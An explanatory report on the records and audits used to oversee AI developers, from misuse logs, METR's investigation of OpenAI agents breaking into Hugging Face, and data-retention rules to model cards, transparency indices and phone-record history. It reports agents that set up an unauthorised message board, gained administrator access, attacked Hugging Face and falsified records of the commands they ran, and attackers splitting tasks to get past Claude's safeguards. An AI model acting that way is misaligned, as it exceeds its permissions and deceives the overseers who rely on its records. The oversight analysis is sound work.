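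The attackers had split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and had told Claude they worked for a security company. Because Anthropic had the text, it could work out the purpose of the whole campaign and estimate that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. It also found that Claude had sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had found an operation that mostly took place outside ChatGPT. According to the report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

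Identity data and metadata (information about a request other than its text) matter most when someone spreads misuse over many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with it. Each account averaged fewer than 700 messages, which wouldn't be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic connected the accounts partly through shared payment methods, internet addresses and synchronised timing.

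The companies choose which cases to publish, so their reports show that the records can expose misuse but not how much misuse the records miss. Outsiders can rarely check the claims. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's November 2025 report left out the technical details, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that they needed to look for the same group elsewhere.

Providers can also study how people use a model without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic described a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. It works roughly as follows:

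1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. Clio drops groups that contain too few people or conversations, because their descriptions could identify someone.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information, and analysts see only those that pass.

In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real data, it revealed a network of accounts that used similarly worded prompts to produce spam for search engines, though none of the prompts would have looked very suspicious alone.

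The insurance regulator in the earlier example could use something like Clio to learn how often a model's users discuss rejected claims, without reading anyone's medical history. But the regulator would have to trust the company to include all the conversations and to ask fair questions about them. The company would also have to keep the text long enough for the tool to summarise it.

### How METR reconstructed the Hugging Face incident

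In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices investigating how the agents had behaved. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about which records the researchers had and which they lacked.

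The team relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and on a message board that the agents had improvised without permission in a storage area for software packages. OpenAI copied 1.2 million entries from the board, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

METR matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, which let it follow how plans spread. It found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The reasoning in the transcripts also helped explain why they joined. They mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, and seemed less interested in stealing the answers.

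Several things were missing or unreliable:

- Times. The transcripts gave an approximate start and end but no time for each action. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.
- Parts of transcripts. Most had small gaps, often because a reset of the agent's workspace had erased recent activity.
- True commands. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.
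- Other conversations. Agents had also exchanged some messages outside the main board.
- The original board. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by July 19, a day before OpenAI made the copy. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed much, but couldn't exclude it.
- The main model. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, so METR couldn't test how it would behave in similar situations.

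METR measured the gaps in a way that other overseers could copy. It picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample that small, the estimate could easily be off by five percentage points, but it is still far more useful to an overseer than an operator's assurance that the logs are complete.

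Access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The researchers first got about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on its seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases the report mentions. But it admits that in some judgement calls it took care not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

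The transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, were also far too long for three people to read, so METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol made mistakes that the researchers took a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

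These records did not help prevent the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble and says agents had been using improvised message boards since May. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on July 16. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. It soon learned that the intruders were its own agents. OpenAI has since begun to watch its agents' reasoning and actions more closely.

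METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Business buyers want short storage and overseers want long storage

A bank that sends a customer's file to an AI provider creates another copy that hackers could steal and courts could demand. Lawyers have to protect privileged documents, and hospitals have to protect patient records. These buyers pay for zero retention so that the provider keeps no copy that could leak.

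A court order can override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. On May 13, 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. The order covered most ChatGPT users and ordinary business customers who connected through their own software. OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on September 26.

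OpenAI said that the preservation order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because the company had nothing of theirs to preserve. An investigator could run into the same problem, since a court order to stop deleting records can't recover text that was never stored. The order probably also made zero retention more attractive to cautious buyers.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring that data be stored for 30 days for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, even for customers who had zero retention for older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through.

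Many buyers objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. Microsoft and other companies restricted their own staff's use of the new models, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). On August 19, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention, and previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. Axios contrasted the offer with Anthropic's rule in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

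About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default in its list of models, which runs up to November 2026, although headlines suggested that the company had dropped the 30-day rule. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention until the new system is ready for them.

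In both systems, the customer can keep the prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, while the provider's software scans them for suspicious patterns. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem, and the customer gets the full alert. Anthropic's system sends warnings directly to the customer, whose staff review them.

This should work well against someone who has stolen a customer's password. The web design firm would get a warning about the attack on the hospital, and would have the text and a good reason to give it to the police. It works less well if the customer is the attacker. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that customers will store the data under their own retention policies, so a dishonest one might be able to delete the evidence as soon as a warning arrives.

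OpenAI partly addresses this by allowing itself to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer when it needs to investigate a severe risk. It can then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a customer who is misusing the model time to stop or switch providers.

Some overseers may be better off when the customer stores the text. A banking regulator can already inspect a bank's records, and may find it easier to get the text from the bank than from an AI company in another country. The bank may also keep the text longer, since banks have to keep many business records for years. But customer storage would make it much harder for an overseer to look for the same attacker across hundreds of companies.

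These arrangements are for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT. Ordinary users therefore leave more records for investigators than the companies that could do the most with a powerful model.

### What EU law will require companies to log

The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Three of its articles deal with logs:

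- Article 12 requires the makers of such systems to build in automatic logging of events that help to identify risks and to monitor how the system works.
- Article 19 requires the makers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems, such as employers and banks, to do the same with the logs they control.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses, including hiring and lending. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, the date has moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. Until then, what companies keep depends on commercial practice and other laws.

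The six-month period and the usual 30 days apply to different records. If a company sells software for ranking job applicants and uses an OpenAI model to read their CVs, the software company has to log the relevant events, for example that the system scored applicant 212 at 3:15 p.m. and ranked her 40th. The Act doesn't require OpenAI to keep the prompts for six months, so the company can keep these logs and still have zero retention with OpenAI.

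The Act therefore avoids much of the conflict between buyers and overseers by giving the duty to companies that already hold the data. It also lets authorities demand the makers' logs. But Article 12 leaves most details open. It lists what the log must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the database searched.

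The duties would not have covered the attack on the hospital. A general coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system, even if someone uses it to commit a crime.

### Activity that commercial records miss

The most worrying gap in these records is a company's internal use of its own models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible for the break-in as an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The model had no customers, so there were no bills to dispute, customer audit logs or identity documents on file. METR could work from transcripts only because OpenAI had kept them for its own purposes. The logging duties in the EU AI Act wouldn't have helped, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

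Providers also cannot see how people use models that they download and run themselves. Whoever runs the model decides whether to keep logs. If they rent the hardware, the only outside record may be the invoice for the chips. Private AI services leave a similar gap, even when a large company runs the model, because they keep no readable text after a session.

Splitting work between accounts is harder to hide than it used to be, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts show. But a provider can only compare accounts on its own service. If an attacker spreads 600 requests evenly over three providers, with 20 accounts at each, every account sends only ten requests and each provider sees only a third of the project. To connect all the accounts, the providers would have to share data on suspicious customers, or an overseer would have to collect it from all of them. Zero retention makes this harder, since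 there may be no text left to compare.

Commercial records also don't usually come with proof that they are complete. One common way to detect deletions is to include in each log entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone later deletes entry 57, the hash in entry 58 no longer matches the entry before it. An outsider who kept a copy of the latest hash from before the deletion can detect the change even if the operator recalculates all the later entries. But this technique can't detect events that the operator never recorded.

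For its customers, Anthropic logs each time an employee opens a stored conversation, and its reviewers can't alter the log. Customers wanted to be sure that nobody was reading their data without good reason, so in this case the buyers are the overseers. The log guards against a curious employee but isn't meant to guard against Anthropic, which runs it.

A better test is to compare records held by different parties. In the hospital example, the web design firm's software received a token count with each of the 180 replies. If the provider gives the investigator a log with 172 requests, the firm's records show that eight are missing. The comparison fails if the firm and the provider are working together or are the same company. Ansari rates none of the twenty methods in the survey, including token counts and account checks, as adequate against a government that has advanced capabilities, runs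 the model itself and wants to hide what it does.

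## Model cards and outside audits used to hold developers to account

Bills and logs can show who used a model and when, but not how often the model gives wrong medical advice or whether it could help someone make a weapon. To learn that, overseers rely mostly on documents the developer writes. The best-known kind, the model card, began as a proposal from researchers rather than a response to customer demand, and companies later turned it into product documentation.

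### From two pages to 186

In 2018 eight Google researchers and a colleague suggested that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record, much as electronic components come with datasheets. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) explained that people often discovered a model's faults only after being harmed by them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems couldn't detect her face. Further research showed that such systems made a disproportionate number of errors on darker-skinned women.

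"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine sections: basic details of the model, its intended uses, factors that might affect its performance, measures of success, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Developers should report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

For example, suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 900 photos of younger adults and 100 photos of older people. If the detector is right about 882 of the first group (98%) and 70 of the second (70%), its overall accuracy is about 95%, which hides how much worse it does on older people.

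Mitchell and colleagues wanted policymakers and people affected by a model, as well as programmers, to read its card. They also expected some commercial demand, because users could compare cards and pick the model that suited them. They let companies keep proprietary training techniques secret, and accepted that companies may not be able to describe the training data in full.

Large developers now publish system cards, which are longer and also report on safety tests and safeguards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, among others. The table compares system cards with the original template.

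| | Model card as proposed in 2018 | System cards for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Models that work worse for some groups of people | Models that could cause serious harm or deceive people |
| Typical tests | Error rates by age, sex and skin type | Help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, deception, flattery, cheating on tasks |
| Outside testers | Not part of the template | Several organisations tried to get around GPT-5's safeguards |
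| The model's own welfare | Not part of the template | Anthropic includes an assessment |

System cards can still be vague about how a company built its model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, which describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from other companies, paid work, users' conversations and material that Anthropic generated. The quoted passage doesn't name the other companies or give each source's share of the data.

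In 2026 Anthropic also published separate reports on catastrophic risk. The August report is 186 pages long, according to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic sets out its case in eight numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then lists ways the case could be wrong and includes Claude's review of the assessment. The report also covers unreleased models.

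Early model cards could help a buyer choose a product, but the newest documents are more useful to regulators, outside evaluators and other researchers. A hospital choosing a chatbot, for example, would have little use for most of what these newer documents contain.

### Whether users reward good documentation

Hugging Face encourages developers to attach a model card to each model they share there, which lets researchers test whether documented models attract more users. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the platform in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111, or 42.8% (their text also gives 44.2%, which doesn't match the counts). Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

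This doesn't show that cards attract users, because a well-funded team with a popular model has more time to write a card and more people asking for one.

The cards also covered some topics far more often than others:

| Section | Share of all cards | Share of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
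| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even among the most popular models, most model cards had no section on limitations. Automated tools had apparently generated about 85% of the sections on environmental impact, which suggests that developers document more when it takes no effort.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a very short one. A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes writing a detailed card for each. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card. The comparison group should account for anything that changed downloads across the platform.

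The team added the cards in two batches. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise for models without new cards. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 48%. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and using a comparison group should have corrected for it anyway. With so few models, chance is at least as good an explanation.

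The design could support a causal claim better than the 90.5% figure can, but these results are too inconsistent to establish one. Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomised studies. Even a clear rise in downloads would not show what had attracted people. The new cards averaged about 600 words, and users may have liked clear instructions more than honest warnings. Downloads from Hugging Face are also usually free, so they reveal little about what paying customers would demand.

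### Three recent measurements of what developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model, such as whether the company disclosed the computing power used to train it. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Much of the fall may come from changes in the index. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged. They also made some questions stricter. A company used to get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

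The index also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored in the bottom half. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

How the information is collected also matters. In 2024, all 14 companies wrote their own reports for the index and often published new facts in them. In 2025, only seven did, and the researchers searched for public information on the other six. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

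Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The evidence supports a decline at particular companies better than an industry-wide fall of 17 points.

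Mamirov and colleagues used a cheaper method, which cost less than $3 in total. Their software searched the web for documentation of 50 models, and three language models voted on whether the documentation covered each topic in detail, briefly or not at all.

The largest gaps were on safety. Tests for deception, false statements and child safety were worth four points each, so the 50 models could lose up to 200 points on each topic. They lost 148 on deception, 124 on false statements and 116 on child safety. Some of the models were small or processed only images, so not every missing test matters equally.

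The Atlas gives xAI about 80%, while Stanford's index gave it 14 out of 100. The two projects covered different models, and the Atlas gives 45% of its points for safety tests and serious risks. Stanford's index puts more weight on how a company built its model, with 34 of its 100 questions on data, computing and other inputs. The Atlas also relies on language models' judgement, and measures whether a document covers a topic, not whether the tests were any good. An overseer who saw only one of these scores could get the wrong impression of xAI.

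*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, products that carry out tasks with little supervision. Experts searched for public information on each and gave the companies four weeks to correct it. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies counts only two.) For the rest, any such documents described only the underlying model, which leaves out a lot because an agent's risks also depend on its tools, memory and permissions.

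### What business customers seem to ask for

The Transparency Index and the Agent Index give different impressions of how open developers are when they sell to businesses. In the Transparency Index, companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) were more open than others and took the top three places. But in the Agent Index, business agents had the most gaps in safety information. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety questions they asked about these agents, compared with 44% for chat products.

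These findings can both be true if business customers want documentation about some topics and not others. For its Breeze agents, for example, HubSpot lists security and privacy certifications and has hired a firm to try to break into the product, but it doesn't publish the method or results of that test. Of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no compliance standards for five and no information on outside testing for 23.

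The evidence on business customers is still thin, because it covers only four companies and IBM's unusually high score may reflect its own priorities. One company that Wan and colleagues invited to take part replied that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The researchers conclude that a company's openness depends mostly on how much it cares about being open. They don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on several of the weakest topics, including training data, computing, and how people use the models.

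### Documentation becomes a legal duty

The EU and California now require some of what customers hadn't obtained. Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. Developers have until August 2027 to document models that were already on the market in August 2025.

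A voluntary code of practice gives developers a form to fill in. The form states who may see each item:

- Companies that build products on the model get information such as its inputs and outputs, its licence, and the software and hardware it needs. Good product documentation would include most of this anyway.
- Regulators can also ask for the amount of computing and energy used in training, how the developer obtained and selected its data, and how it looked for bias or unsuitable material.

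Developers who sign this part of the code keep each version of the form for ten years after the model's release. For the most powerful models, the code's safety chapter also requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a report on serious risks, and usually to get an outside evaluation. The Act exempts most free, open-source models from the basic documentation, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

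A bank choosing a model has little reason to ask how many operations its training took, but a regulator could compare the number with other records. The developer in the earlier example rented 20,000 chips for 60 days, enough for at most about 10²⁶ operations. If its form lists 4 × 10²⁵, the chips would have run at about 40% of full speed, which is plausible for training. If the form lists 5 × 10²⁴, which is half the EU's threshold for systemic risk, they would have run at only 5%, and the regulator could ask the developer what else it used them for.

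California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to:

- publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part
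- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally

All the developers it covers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The duty on internal use is especially valuable, because commercial records miss most of that use. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. These provisions give an overseer some reason to believe the documents, though a large AI company could easily afford the fine.

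Neither law requires a regulator to check every document. The AI Office can demand information and test a model itself, but it is not required to. California's legislature considered requiring yearly outside audits from 2030 but dropped the idea before passing the bill.

### Audits that grew out of business customers' demands

Companies already pay for a lot of outside auditing. The most common kind in the United States is SOC 2, created by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, for companies that hold other companies' data. It is cheaper for a supplier to hire an auditor once and show every customer the result than to answer a long list of security questions from each one.

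A SOC 2 audit works like this:

1. The company decides which of its systems to include. Security is compulsory, and the company chooses whether to add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality or privacy.
2. It describes its controls, for example that it removes an employee's access within a day of their leaving.
3. An accounting firm tests the controls. A Type 1 audit assesses their design on a single date, while a Type 2 audit also tests whether they worked over a period, often between three and twelve months.
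4. The firm gives its opinion and lists any failures. The company usually shows the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

Say a hospital reads the audit report on a company that sells a medical chatbot. The auditor checked 25 of the 140 employees who left that year and found that one could still log in nine days after leaving. This is useful to the hospital because a former employee might steal patient records, but a health regulator can't learn from it whether the chatbot recommends dangerous doses.

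ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard specifically for AI. It requires a company to have an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, make someone responsible for them and keep improving how it manages them. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and must justify leaving out any of the 38 listed controls. A certification body then audits the company, issues a three-year certificate and returns each year for a shorter check.

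ISO 42001 doesn't set a limit on dangerous abilities or require the auditor to test a model. A company whose model helps with biological weapons could hold the same certificate as one whose model refuses, as long as both companies followed a satisfactory process. A committee of national standards bodies wrote the standard, but customers are a large part of why companies pay to be certified.

For both audits, the company chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the audit covers. A strict auditor risks losing the client to a more lenient one, although professional rules and outside reviews of auditors limit the pressure to be lenient. Customers also make it harder for the company to exclude the service that holds their data, because they want the audit to cover it. They have much less reason to insist that it cover the computers on which the company trains its next model.

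### Why developers withhold detail

Developers give several reasons for not publishing more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information could help malicious people and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Documentation also takes time, and one company that declined to take part in the Transparency Index told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy. The risk of lawsuits may also discourage developers from disclosing training data. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

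The concern about misuse is strongest for details such as how to get around a safeguard. It is weaker for energy use, but ten of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index didn't disclose their energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

Competition is a more serious obstacle to disclosure, because rivals could learn from a successful training method. IBM discloses nearly everything on Stanford's list and has stayed in business, but it isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it probably has less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic.

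Most of these reasons apply to publishing the information, not to sharing it in confidence. The EU's form therefore reserves many details for regulators. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe what they removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. An outside evaluator could also read everything and publish only its conclusions.

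### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report under two arrangements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20, 2026. They had read the internal version of the risk report but had no other special access.

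Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

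On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Akinai (2026), reporting for the Japanese site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, adds that the six-person team has company computers and a place to work, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

METR published two results from this closer access on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thinks Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had a threshold and a process for applying it could easily have missed this.

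The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the cuts and say whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

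The table compares these reviews with an ordinary security audit.

| | SOC 2 | METR's October review | METR's November research study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's security controls | Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Evidence | Samples of company records | The internal risk report | Extensive internal information |
| Company's control over the result | Chooses the scope and who may read the report | Could veto or cut the review, but cut nothing | Could cut confidential information, and cut most of the best evidence |
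| Readers | Mostly customers | The public | The public |

Closer access gave METR better grounds for its judgement but made that judgement harder for the public to check. Other experts can't repeat the analysis without the missing evidence, and even METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of it. The public therefore has to trust METR's competence and independence.

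Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a non-profit that raises donations, though it needs Anthropic's permission to continue its work there. Anthropic has also chosen SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is easier to question, because it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients.

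Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reports that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

### The auditors due by the end of December

Six companies have now promised to bring in outsiders. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). The accord gave no dates. In early December the White House published some, with SpaceX, xAI's owner, now listed in its place:

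- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies will therefore have to hire their auditors at least a month before the standards are due. This could be useful if the auditors help make the standards strict and easy to test. The auditors could also end up checking whether a company follows rules it wrote for itself, as in an ISO 42001 audit.

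Much depends on the kind of auditor each company hires. Anthropic describes the pledge as covering "independent external auditors or evaluators", which seems to allow either an accounting firm or a group like METR. An accounting firm would know how to test whether staff follow a procedure, but might not notice that a model had behaved well only because it recognised a test. METR's staff are better prepared to notice this, but a small non-profit can't easily examine six of the largest AI companies at once.

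The list of deadlines doesn't specify what the auditors may see, whether they will publish their findings, or what happens if they find a serious fault. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

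## Telephone bills and nuclear accounts, two older cases with known outcomes

Six AI companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31, but these auditors have not reported on anything yet, and most of the tools that could help them are only a few years old. Telephone companies and nuclear plants have kept detailed records for much longer. Phone companies logged calls to bill for them, and police and intelligence agencies came to depend on the logs. Nuclear plants measure their uranium and plutonium because both are valuable and dangerous, and international inspectors use the results to check that nobody has taken any for a bomb.

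### How phone bills became evidence

A company that charges by the call has to record who called whom, when and for how long. In the 1970s US phone companies did this for long-distance ("toll") calls, which cost extra, but usually not for local ones. The Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) describes how police worked around the missing local records.

In March 1976 someone robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then began making threatening calls to her. She described a car to police, who traced it to Michael Lee Smith. At their request, and without a warrant, the phone company attached a pen register to Smith's line, which records the numbers a person dials but not the conversation. It recorded a call to McDonough the same day. Police used this and other evidence to get a search warrant, and found that Smith had a phone book with the page listing McDonough turned down.

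Phone companies already used pen registers to check bills, detect fraud and find faulty dials. The court ruled five to three that the police hadn't needed a warrant, because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. Smith argued that local calls should be different, since the company didn't normally record them. The majority replied that constitutional protection shouldn't depend on how a private company chose to bill its customers.

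But the evidence did depend on it. If the police had wanted to know whom Smith had called locally a month earlier, before anyone attached the device, the company would probably have had no record to give them.

### The 18-month rule

In 1963 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, ordered them to keep toll records for six months so that customers could see the basis of their charges. According to Consumers Union (2017), a consumer group, the companies supported the FCC's 1985 proposal to drop the requirement. They wanted cheaper record systems, thought six months was enough for most records, and pointed out that police could ask them to preserve the records of particular suspects.

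The Justice Department objected that toll records were often essential for prosecuting complex conspiracies. The FCC agreed and tripled the retention period to 18 months. Companies have to keep the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call.

By then the rule had little to do with customers. The FCC's *Part 42, Section 42.6, Preservation of Records of Communications Common Carriers* (2019) states that the agency developed the requirement for the FBI. The FCC estimates that 49 companies each spend two hours a year on it, at a total cost of $4,306. It admits that the burden is very difficult to quantify, and its estimate leaves out the harm to customers if someone steals the records. Consumers Union gives the example of Securus, a prison phone company from which more than 70 million call records, covering nearly two and a half years, leaked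 in 2015.

### What flat-rate plans changed

Suppose a phone company charges 20 cents a minute and a customer makes a 12-minute call. The company needs a record of the call to justify the $2.40 on the bill. If the customer pays $30 a month for unlimited calls, the bill is $30 whether or not the company keeps a record.

By 2006 the change had begun to worry investigators. Con artists were tricking phone companies into handing over customers' records, then selling them, so EPIC, a privacy group, asked the FCC to limit how long companies could keep the data. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security opposed any limit. According to *Who gets first dibs on pretexted customer data?* (Lasar, 2006), the departments also complained that companies were keeping too little, and that shorter storage of flat-rate data had "significantly diminished the availability of call records".

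The 18-month rule didn't fully solve this, because the FCC had written it in billing terms. Consumers Union notes that some companies argued the rule no longer applied to them, since calls under a flat-rate plan weren't toll calls. Flat-rate plans therefore weakened both the legal duty to keep call records and the commercial reason for keeping them.

It is unclear how many records disappeared. Companies still had other uses for them, such as detecting fraud and settling payments with other carriers. But the government had come to depend on decisions that companies made for their own reasons. A 2015 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to warn the congressional intelligence committees within 15 days of learning that a phone company has cut the time it keeps call records to less than 18 months. The law gives Congress time to react, but doesn't require the company to keep the records.

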